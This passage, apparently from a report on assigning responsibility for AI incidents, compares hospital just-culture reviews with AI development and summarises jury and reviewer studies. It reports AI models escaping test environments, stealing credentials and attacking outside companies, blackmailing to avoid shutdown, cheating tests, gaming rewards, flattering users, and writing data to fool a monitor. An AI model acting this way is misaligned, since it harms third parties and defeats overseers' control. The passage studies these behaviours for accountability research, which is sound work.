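The decision to leave them out is nevertheless easy to trace, because particular people made it, for stated reasons and after seeing test results. It left in place biased reasoning that it had not created and that Anthropic was not yet measuring.

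### Eighty flawed exercises

Anthropic also suspects reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. Its staff have sometimes traced such a habit to its source. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The habit came from training exercises whose instructions did mention a reviewer. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the exercises and resumed from an earlier point.

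Hospital incident analysis works well when a model learns a behaviour from a faulty training exercise. Somebody built the exercise and can fix it, as with a badly labelled drawer in a hospital. Management decisions also matter, as they do when a ward is understaffed. By the spring, for example, Anthropic was producing exercises faster than its systems could check them.

To find out how much damage such exercises can do, the company's researchers trained a large model on 80 real ones that they knew a model could exploit. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, report that the model never launched an unauthorised attack in their simulations before this training, but afterwards it broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, a model trained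 this way carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. Most ordinary alignment tests showed little sign of the problem.

The before-and-after comparison is strong evidence that concentrated training on flawed exercises can make a model dangerous. It is weaker evidence about Mythos 5, one of the eight models that never attacked Hugging Face in the simulation. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a "plausible risk factor" for the summer's incidents, and Anthropic does not think it was the only cause. Similarly, doctors know that smoking causes lung cancer but often cannot prove that it caused a particular smoker's cancer.

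### When several harmless changes combine

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a tentative explanation. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what the model remembered about each user, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

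If that is right, nobody can single out one change as the cause of the problem. Under the York test, several of the changes could be causes at once, even if the teams behind them did sound work. Reason's Swiss cheese model describes the same pattern. But a hospital reviewer can inspect the alarm and the storage drawer separately and see what is wrong with each, whereas OpenAI could have discovered this problem only by testing the combined model. The decision to release that combination is therefore the one that most needs explaining.

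Training data can combine in the same way. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a small model on examples of cheating, each paired with an instruction that invited it. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much the same as before training. When they added clean examples until the cheating examples made up a fifth of the data, the rate under that instruction rose to 16%. Their explanation is that the clean examples teach the model to associate the bad behaviour with the instruction. An auditor who tested the cheating examples alone would have found little effect and had no reason to object to the clean ones.

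Even a developer that screens its training data and finds nothing wrong can end up with a misaligned model. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model but pass a monitor similar to Anthropic's own. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. Claude was trying to beat the monitor and could practise against it, so the result does not show how often harmless-looking data misaligns a model by accident.

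Researchers can sometimes trace a behaviour back to the training data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses training data attribution, which estimates how a model would change if certain examples were added or removed. Models trained on one selection of 5% of a harmful data set gave misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, compared with only 20% for a different 5%. A developer could use such estimates to find the worst examples, at least in data it already suspects.

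Even when a learned behaviour can be traced to its source, that source may not be anyone's decision about the model. In tests published in 2025, models from several companies blackmailed a fictional man who threatened to shut them down. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic had traced the tendency to internet text, including decades of science fiction about machines that lie to protect themselves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise argues that discussion of AI in a model's initial training text shapes its behaviour, and warns that later training may not easily overwrite this effect. The novelists and forum users who wrote that text made no decision about Claude, but Anthropic decided to train on it, as its competitors do, chose what further training the model needed, and released the result.

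### What "no root cause" leaves open

A developer that finds no root cause has failed to learn where a tendency came from. That failure can sound like a finding that nobody is responsible, because it is easy to confuse with the answers to three other questions:

- Did the developer know that the model had the tendency?
- Could it have prevented the harm without knowing the origin?
- Was it reasonable to release or use the model, given what the developer knew?

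Anthropic had already published milder examples of biased reasoning and recklessness, but it had not been measuring biased reasoning across training runs. It had also never given a model a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but had no test for it before launch. Both companies therefore knew of these tendencies but not how strong they were, partly because they had not tested for them.

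A developer may also be responsible for what it should have known, and that changes as research advances. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, to behave badly in unrelated situations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) notes that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict it. A developer that caused the effect unknowingly had a good excuse only until the results were published. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes an attempt to predict misalignment from the training data by having a language model rate the data on four known drivers of the effect. If such forecasts prove reliable, a developer that doesn't use them will find it harder to argue that nobody could have known.

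How foreseeable a behaviour was also depends on how precisely one describes it. Probably nobody could have predicted that Mythos 5 would register with a disposable email address and publish three versions of a malicious package. It was much easier to foresee that a model doing a hacking exercise with its safeguards off might attack the wrong target. Foreseeing that general risk is enough for a developer to take precautions such as cutting off the internet.

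The incidents were clearly preventable. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It also tested a filter from its coding product that checks each proposed action before the model carries it out. The filter would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Neither measure depends on knowing why the models behaved as they did. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis cut deaths from childbed fever in a Vienna hospital by making doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution, long before anyone had identified the bacteria responsible.

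Developers can also train a fault away without knowing its cause. Anthropic did not at first know why its Claude 4 models failed tests like the one involving blackmail. It later found that training on a small set of conversations in which the model advises users about ethical dilemmas could reduce the failure rate to zero. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repaired a misaligned model by training it on a few hundred harmless examples.

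Deployers and operators can also sometimes stop a learned behaviour by giving clearer instructions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models a programming task in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five of the models cheated, in 88% of their runs. After the researchers added one sentence stating which took priority, no model cheated in 280 runs. Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5 showed that instructions are not always so effective. A developer that does not know where a behaviour came from cannot be sure when it will return, which is a reason to rely on physical barriers and to release the model more cautiously.

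Investigators can use emails, test results and minutes to determine whether people acted reasonably in releasing a model. Anthropic's choice between the two versions of Mythos 5 looks worse now than it did then, when the measured difference was small. A reviewer would want to know whether anyone asked for more tests before the company chose the more usable version. Some expert testers told OpenAI that its updated model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it because its other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI has since called this decision "the wrong call", a judgement it could make with only a tentative theory of what had gone wrong in training.

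### Matthias's responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines do cause harms for which nobody is responsible. The classic statement of this view is Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the same principle as Porter and colleagues, that moral responsibility requires control and knowledge. An ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

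A learning machine breaks this arrangement because it changes its own rules as it runs. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its program since leaving the factory. A machine that learns by trial and error will also inevitably make errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Society must then either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

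The argument applies less strongly to the developers of today's AI agents than to the makers of that lift. The lift keeps learning after installation, whereas a model such as Mythos 5 does nearly all its learning before release, so its developer can test the finished model, though not in every situation. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling the lifts if the manual does not properly warn of their dangers. He treats this as a separate point, but it covers most of what a reviewer would ask about in the AI cases.

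Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, so he disagrees both with pessimists who want to halt the technology and with optimists who hope to bridge the gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that gaps exist but welcomes some of them. Some moral choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone, and Danaher sees an advantage in handing some of these over to machines. That might apply to a system that decides which of two patients gets the last ventilator, but it does not apply to Mythos 5, which could simply have stopped.

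In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) gives the reply most useful to investigators, arguing that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. Kiener's example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. If the parents ask what happened and what precautions he took, he owes them an answer. In Kiener's view, a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault and cannot explain in detail how it happened.

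After an accident with a driverless lorry, Kiener's rule could apply to the engineers, the testers and the operators, and it could equally apply to a developer that cannot explain its model's behaviour. But the rule requires less than blame does, so it leaves open Matthias's worry that nobody may deserve blame. It also requires that each person caused the harm. When the origin of a behaviour is unknown, nobody can show that the engineer who wrote one exercise out of thousands caused the harm. Causation is easier to show for the managers who approved the release, because the model would not have been in use without their approval.

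A gap therefore remains, but it is narrower than Matthias thought. People chose how to test Mythos 5, which safeguards to switch off and when to release it, and they can answer for those choices even if nobody chose or foresaw the model's particular way of reasoning.

### Corrected models and shared flaws

A hospital that coaches a nurse expects the same person to come back and do better, whereas a developer that corrects a model produces a different version, which users may get overnight. Mythos 5.1 scored about 1.6 for biased reasoning, compared with about 4 for Mythos 5, but the lower score does not excuse the earlier model's conduct or explain why it occurred. Investigators need the version that erred to study the cause, so the developer has to preserve it after replacing it.

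Reason's question about past unsafe acts becomes harder to apply when a new version replaces a model. If Mythos 5.1 misbehaves, it is unclear whether Mythos 5's history should count against it. It makes more sense to keep the record under the developer's name, because the developer remains and can repeat its mistakes. Correcting a model can also introduce new faults. OpenAI's GPT-4o update did so although it was meant as an improvement, and Anthropic's reward for honesty taught a model to add too many disclaimers. A hospital therefore needs to retest an agent after an update.

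Unlike hospitals, developers can restore the previous version of a model. OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update on 28 April and finished in about 24 hours. It did not need to know which change was responsible, because it removed all of them, including any that had helped.

The other difference is that every copy of a model has the same flaws. A nurse's bad habit affects her own patients, and colleagues with different habits may catch her mistakes. Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in only some of its runs at AISI, so copies with the same tendencies do not always act alike.

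This weakens the second check, one of the hospital's standard defences. Suppose a pharmacist and the colleague who checks her work each miss one dangerous dose in 20. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only one dose in 400. If the hospital instead uses two copies of one model that each miss one in 20, and both miss the same kind of dose, the pair still misses one in 20.

Rare flaws also matter when a model has many users. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. A fault that seriously harmed one user in a million each week would harm 500 people a week, but a hospital with 2,000 staff using the same model would wait nearly ten years, on average, for its first case. The hospital could hardly be expected to notice the pattern. The developer is far better placed to do so, unless its customers have signed agreements under which it keeps no records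 of what its model did.

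## Whether people who assign blame agree with one another

Even if investigators know exactly what an AI agent did and who made each decision behind it, somebody still has to judge those decisions, and two competent people should reach much the same judgement. If they don't, one hospital will coach a pharmacist who approves doses without reading them, and another will dismiss a pharmacist who does the same.

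Nobody seems to have tested whether trained reviewers agree on blame when given a complete file on an AI incident. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people read or watch a short case and say who was at fault. These people disagree a good deal, even when given the same facts and definitions.

### One piece of conduct, three labels

The most direct test of the hospital categories is a Spanish study, *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture* (Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues, 2026). The team made seven comic-style videos of real incidents in hospitals, health centres and nursing homes, and showed them, two per session, to 449 people. Of these, 318 worked in health care or managed it, and 131 were community representatives such as patient advocates, journalists and social media influencers.

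Each video showed several behaviours. Participants received definitions of the three categories and labelled each behaviour as honest error (the researchers' term for human error), at-risk or reckless before any discussion. The researchers had set a reference answer for each behaviour in advance.

Of 2,976 possible labels, 2,610 were usable, and 48.4% of those matched the reference. Most of the unusable labels were blanks. For three pieces of conduct in a video about a primary care consultation, about half of the primary care staff gave no usable answer, which suggests that some conduct does not fit a single category.

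| Reference answer | Judgements | Called human error | Called at-risk | Called reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | 1,125 | 48.3% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| At-risk behaviour | 1,307 | 24.2% | 46.0% | 29.8% |
| Reckless behaviour | 178 | 9.0% | 23.6% | 67.4% |

Participants matched the reference 48.4% of the time. If they had assigned the same number of each label at random, they would have matched it about 36.5% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored (48.4 − 36.5) / (100 − 36.5), or about 0.19.

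The 67.4% for recklessness looks better, but it comes from only 178 judgements, and it doesn't measure how often people call conduct reckless when it is not. That error rate matters more to a nurse who is afraid of being dismissed. Participants chose "reckless" in 557 (23%) of the 2,432 judgements where the reference answer was something else. Of the 677 times they chose "reckless", 120 matched the reference answer.

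Participants agreed most about a video in which a nursing assistant prepares medication incorrectly and a resident receives medication meant for someone else. Most (55.9%) called the preparation human error, and 72.9% called giving the medication to the wrong resident at-risk behavior, because nobody had made the expected checks. Even on the second judgment, two participants picked at random would have chosen the same label only about six times in ten.

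Community representatives used "reckless" most often (29.8% of their labels) and nursing home staff least often (20.4%), but the groups had watched different videos. After accounting for this, Lorenzo and colleagues found no clear difference between groups in how often people matched the reference. People with the same kind of job disagreed with one another, so a hospital would not resolve the disagreement by choosing reviewers from a different profession.

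The 48.4% is not a failure rate for just culture, for three reasons. Lorenzo and colleagues chose conduct near the boundaries between categories, and people would presumably agree more on clear cases. The reference answers were also the researchers' own, so a participant who disagreed with one may have been right. The professional who supplied each incident proposed a label, 60 health workers tried out the videos, and three researchers settled the discrepancies. Finally, no patient in the videos died, because the researchers did not want the outcome to dominate people's judgement of the conduct.

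The low agreement on at-risk behaviour is the most worrying result for AI incidents, because that category included the conduct of all three parties to the gentamicin overdose and AISI's decision to leave its internet connection open. A second reviewer could easily have graded any of them differently.

### When the patient dies

There was good reason to leave out fatal cases, because the severity of an injury can affect how reviewers judge the care. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient had been harmed. They wrote two versions of each case, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

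This is outcome bias, which Marx called severity bias, and experience investigating incidents does not remove it. For *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) recruited 212 people through the social network X, including 41 with expertise in patient safety. Everyone read about three incidents and what an investigation had found. One incident ended in little or no harm, one in severe harm and one in death, and the researchers varied which incident had which ending. Participants then chose from a list of recommendations, two of which were punitive.

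| Group | Chose a punitive recommendation after little or no harm | Chose one after a death |
|---|---|---|
| Public (100 people) | 25.0% | 34.0% |
| Healthcare staff (71) | 12.7% | 25.4% |
| Safety experts (41) | 14.6% | 24.4% |

The increase among experts was four people, which is weak evidence on its own, but the other groups also showed an increase. When the patient died, participants rated staff only 0.26 points more responsible on a five-point scale. Ratings differed more between groups of judges, averaging 3.67 among the public and 2.82 among experts with a clinical background. So the responsibility assigned to a nurse may depend more on who reviews her case than on whether her patient survived.

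Outcome bias can make reviewers agree for a bad reason. If they all know that the patient died, they may all lean towards calling the conduct reckless, and this would look like an improvement in a study that measured only agreement.

Lea and colleagues want researchers to test whether hiding the outcome from investigators helps. Hiding it is difficult on a ward where everyone knows who died. It may be easier with an AI agent, because someone can give a reviewer only the logs and minutes recorded up to the moment of a decision. The reviewer could then judge the hospital committee's decision to drop the second check before reading what happened to the patient. She would still guess that something had gone wrong, because she had been asked to review the decision.

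### Mock jurors and the AI's share of the fault

Jurors who divide fault by percentage have a harder task than reviewers who choose one of three labels, and some jurors want to assign part of the fault to the machine. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to the machine's share with 199 American adults, who each judged two of four invented cases.

In one case, a novelist emails his unpublished book to a friend, who uploads it to an AI system for comments. The company trains the system on the upload, strangers extract long passages and post them online, and the novelist loses a $100,000 book deal. The other cases involve a scammer who uses a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, a diet plan that ends in kidney damage, and an AI system that deletes a shop's records.

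The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. They then learned that the system is not a legal person, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they saw some of the legal rules that turn percentages of fault into money, and gave their final figures.

In the first phase, 69 of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks for both cases (36%) gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. Jurors assigned it some fault in nearly 40% of verdicts on the leaked book and the deleted records, where the company's product had clearly contributed to the loss, and in 16% and 10% of verdicts on the other two cases. Jurors who thought of everyday AI systems as having plans or feelings gave the AI hardly more fault than others did.

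Jurors given the same facts about the deleted records reached very different verdicts. Most assigned the system none of the blame. One gave it 65% because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and another gave it 35%, reasoning that it could delete only what the company's settings allowed.

When the AI was no longer an option, its share had to go somewhere. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when some of that share goes to the victim or the user. They counted leakage in 73% of the affected verdicts by one method and 27% by another. Three jurors who began with identical figures for the leaked book show why:

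| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's entire 15% share of the blame to the company, so none leaked. Under Juror C, blame leaked by any measure, because the victim and the user together gained more than the AI lost, and the company's share fell. The novelist would recover $90,000 under A's verdict and $75,000 under C's.

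The two methods differ on Juror B, who simply scaled up the other three shares until they added up to 100%. Anyone who thinks that the company should answer for its AI system will say that B leaked eight points, two to the victim and six to the user. By that standard, 71 of 97 verdicts leaked. Anyone who thinks that the AI's share should just drop out will say that B leaked nothing, because the ratios between the other parties did not change. By that standard, 26 of 95 verdicts leaked. (The second method cannot handle two verdicts that gave the AI all the fault.)

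Both standards have support in American law. A Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19% of the fault to the employer's 45%, as Juror A added the AI's share to the company's. In a California case, some defendants who together had half of the fault could not pay, so the court divided their half between two others in proportion to those defendants' own shares, which rose from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. The range from 27% to 73% therefore reflects a disagreement about who should be held responsible for an AI system, and a larger sample would not narrow it.

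The lower figure is the better evidence that jurors actively turned against the victim or the user, but even it may be too high. No comparison group answered twice with the AI still available, so some jurors may just have changed their minds.

Another result matters more for courts that use percentages. Nguyen and colleagues asked the jurors whether each party had helped to cause the harm, had intended it, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. They looked at pairs of parties that a juror thought had contributed without intending harm. When the juror answered yes to more of the two prevention questions for one party, that party received at least as much fault as the other 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. When the juror's answers were the same for both parties, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared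 with 27% at random. The jurors could rank the parties fairly well but were poor at putting numbers on the difference, which a legal threshold at 50% or 51% requires.

Knowing the legal rules made little difference. Of 258 verdicts from jurors who saw a rule with a threshold, 10 crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One juror cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, which was just enough for the victim to be paid, and gave almost the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51% by assuming that it had promised to keep the book safe, which the case did not mention. None of the jurors who explained their change mentioned the rule. This was a weak test of some rules, because few jurors had started close enough to the threshold to be tempted to cross it.

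### Doctors who disagree with an AI

Experiments on radiologists show how much a verdict can depend on what the AI did. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told more than 1,300 people about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer and was now facing a lawsuit. The participants were ordinary members of the public acting as jurors, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

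| What jurors heard about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. A harsher verdict in the fourth row need not be bias, since a doctor who dismisses a correct warning is arguably more careless than one who got no warning. But the jurors who had no error rates seem to have overestimated how reliable the warning was. Bernstein thinks people tend to believe that AI is "magic and gets everything perfect". When jurors knew that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for the missed bleed fell by 24 percentage points. The outcome of a case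 may therefore depend on whether a lawyer presents the false alarm rate to the jury.

Jurors in several of these groups were also nearly evenly split. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half found the radiologist at fault and half did not, although all had read the same account.

In a follow-up by Bernstein's team, the radiologist again overlooked a bleed that the AI had flagged. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of jurors found fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice. This difference is easier to defend because the second look is part of the radiologist's conduct.

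People who disagree individually can still agree on average. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. American juries decide whether a doctor was negligent, while German courts rely heavily on medical experts the judge appoints. All three groups read about a cancer patient who was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on her chemotherapy dose, and rated the doctor's decision from 1 (unreasonable) to 7 (reasonable).

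Every group thought it more reasonable to accept the AI's advice than to reject it when the AI recommended the standard dose, but accepting and rejecting were rated about equally reasonable when it recommended an unusual dose. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reported the original experiment, with 2,000 American adults, and the new American results repeat its pattern.

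The physicians were more lenient overall. Their average rating for a doctor who rejected standard advice was 5.3, compared with 4.7 in both lay groups. Within each group, ratings typically varied by about 1.5 points either side of the average, much more than any of these differences between groups. A court hears from only one jury or a few experts, so the judgments it gets may be far from the group average.

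### Drivers and robots

Experiments on autonomous machines give conflicting results. Awad, Levine and colleagues found in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020) that when a person and a machine shared the driving and both made a mistake, people blamed the machine less. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado found in *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (2021) that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. Awad worked on both studies, so the conflict probably comes more from the situations than from the researchers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that whether people blame the machine more depends on the comparison. When a person is in the car with the machine, people have someone else to blame.

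Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found something similar when they gave 513 people a story about a farm fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Depending on the version, a human employee, a company or a robot chose the fertiliser, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions a dry season made many local people ill, and in others heavy rain washed the danger away.

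Knowledge affected blame most. All three received much more blame when they knew about the pollution, and people were about as willing to say that the robot knew as that the employee did. Jurors may therefore be quick to decide that an AI agent "knew" of a risk, even though experts who reran Mythos 5 hundreds of times could not establish that it did.

People blamed the robot less when residents fell ill than when nobody did, the reverse of ordinary outcome bias. Stuart and Kneer suspect that after an actual injury people look for a responsible human. The effect was small and reached statistical significance only when the robot knew about the pollution, so the experiment needs replication before anyone relies on it. If the effect is real, serious harm could shift blame from the agent to the nearest person, who may be in Elish's crumple zone.

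Small differences between stories make such results hard to compare. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* used three versions of a story about a legal decision made jointly by a person and an AI. The versions differed in what the AI did, how much authority the person had and whether the person could step in. Its authors acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these differences changed people's judgements.

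### What trained reviewers might do differently

Unlike the people in these experiments, a hospital's reviewers can interview the nurse, visit the ward and argue with one another. Lorenzo and colleagues excluded anyone who had served on a patient safety or just culture committee, and collected the labels before any discussion. Lea and colleagues included experienced investigators, but each worked alone from a short summary. None of these experiments measured how often two trained panels with the full file would reach the same verdict.

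Arithmetic gives a rough idea of what a panel could achieve. Suppose each reviewer recognises reckless conduct 67% of the time and wrongly calls other conduct reckless 23% of the time, as in the Spanish study. If three reviewers vote independently, the results depend on how many votes a finding of recklessness needs:

| Votes needed to find conduct reckless | Reckless conduct correctly found | Other conduct wrongly called reckless |
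|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 67% | 23% |
| Two of three | 75% | 13% |
| All three | 31% | 1% |

Requiring a unanimous vote would protect nearly every nurse who was not reckless, but it would miss most of those who were. Real panels would probably do worse than the table suggests, because reviewers tend to misjudge the same cases. Discussion could help if one member notices a fact that the others missed, but it could also lead to groupthink, a risk that Lea and colleagues mention.

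More evidence might not make reviewers agree either, since the experts in the study by In and colleagues often disagreed even when they had the same logs.

A study that could settle whether reviewers agree would start with a complete file from a real AI incident, including logs, settings, minutes and interviews. Researchers would assign trained reviewers at random to, say, 30 panels of three. Working alone, each reviewer would grade the developer, the deployer and the operator, and the panel would grade them again after discussion. Researchers would tell a third of the panels that the incident injured someone, a third that it did no damage, and a third nothing about the outcome. Some panels would also divide the fault by percentage.

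The researchers could then measure how often separate panels agree, whether discussion helps, and how much the outcome sways them. They would need several incidents, some clear and some borderline, to avoid concentrating on hard cases as the Spanish study did. Lorenzo and colleagues have called for parts of this, including random allocation, tests of training and decision tools, and comparison with real or reconstructed investigations. Lea and colleagues want research on teams and on hiding the outcome.

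The hacking tests of summer 2026 would be suitable material for checking whether panels agree, because much of the evidence is already public. If half the panels graded AISI's open connection as at-risk and the other half as reckless, AISI's grade would depend on which panel reviewed it.
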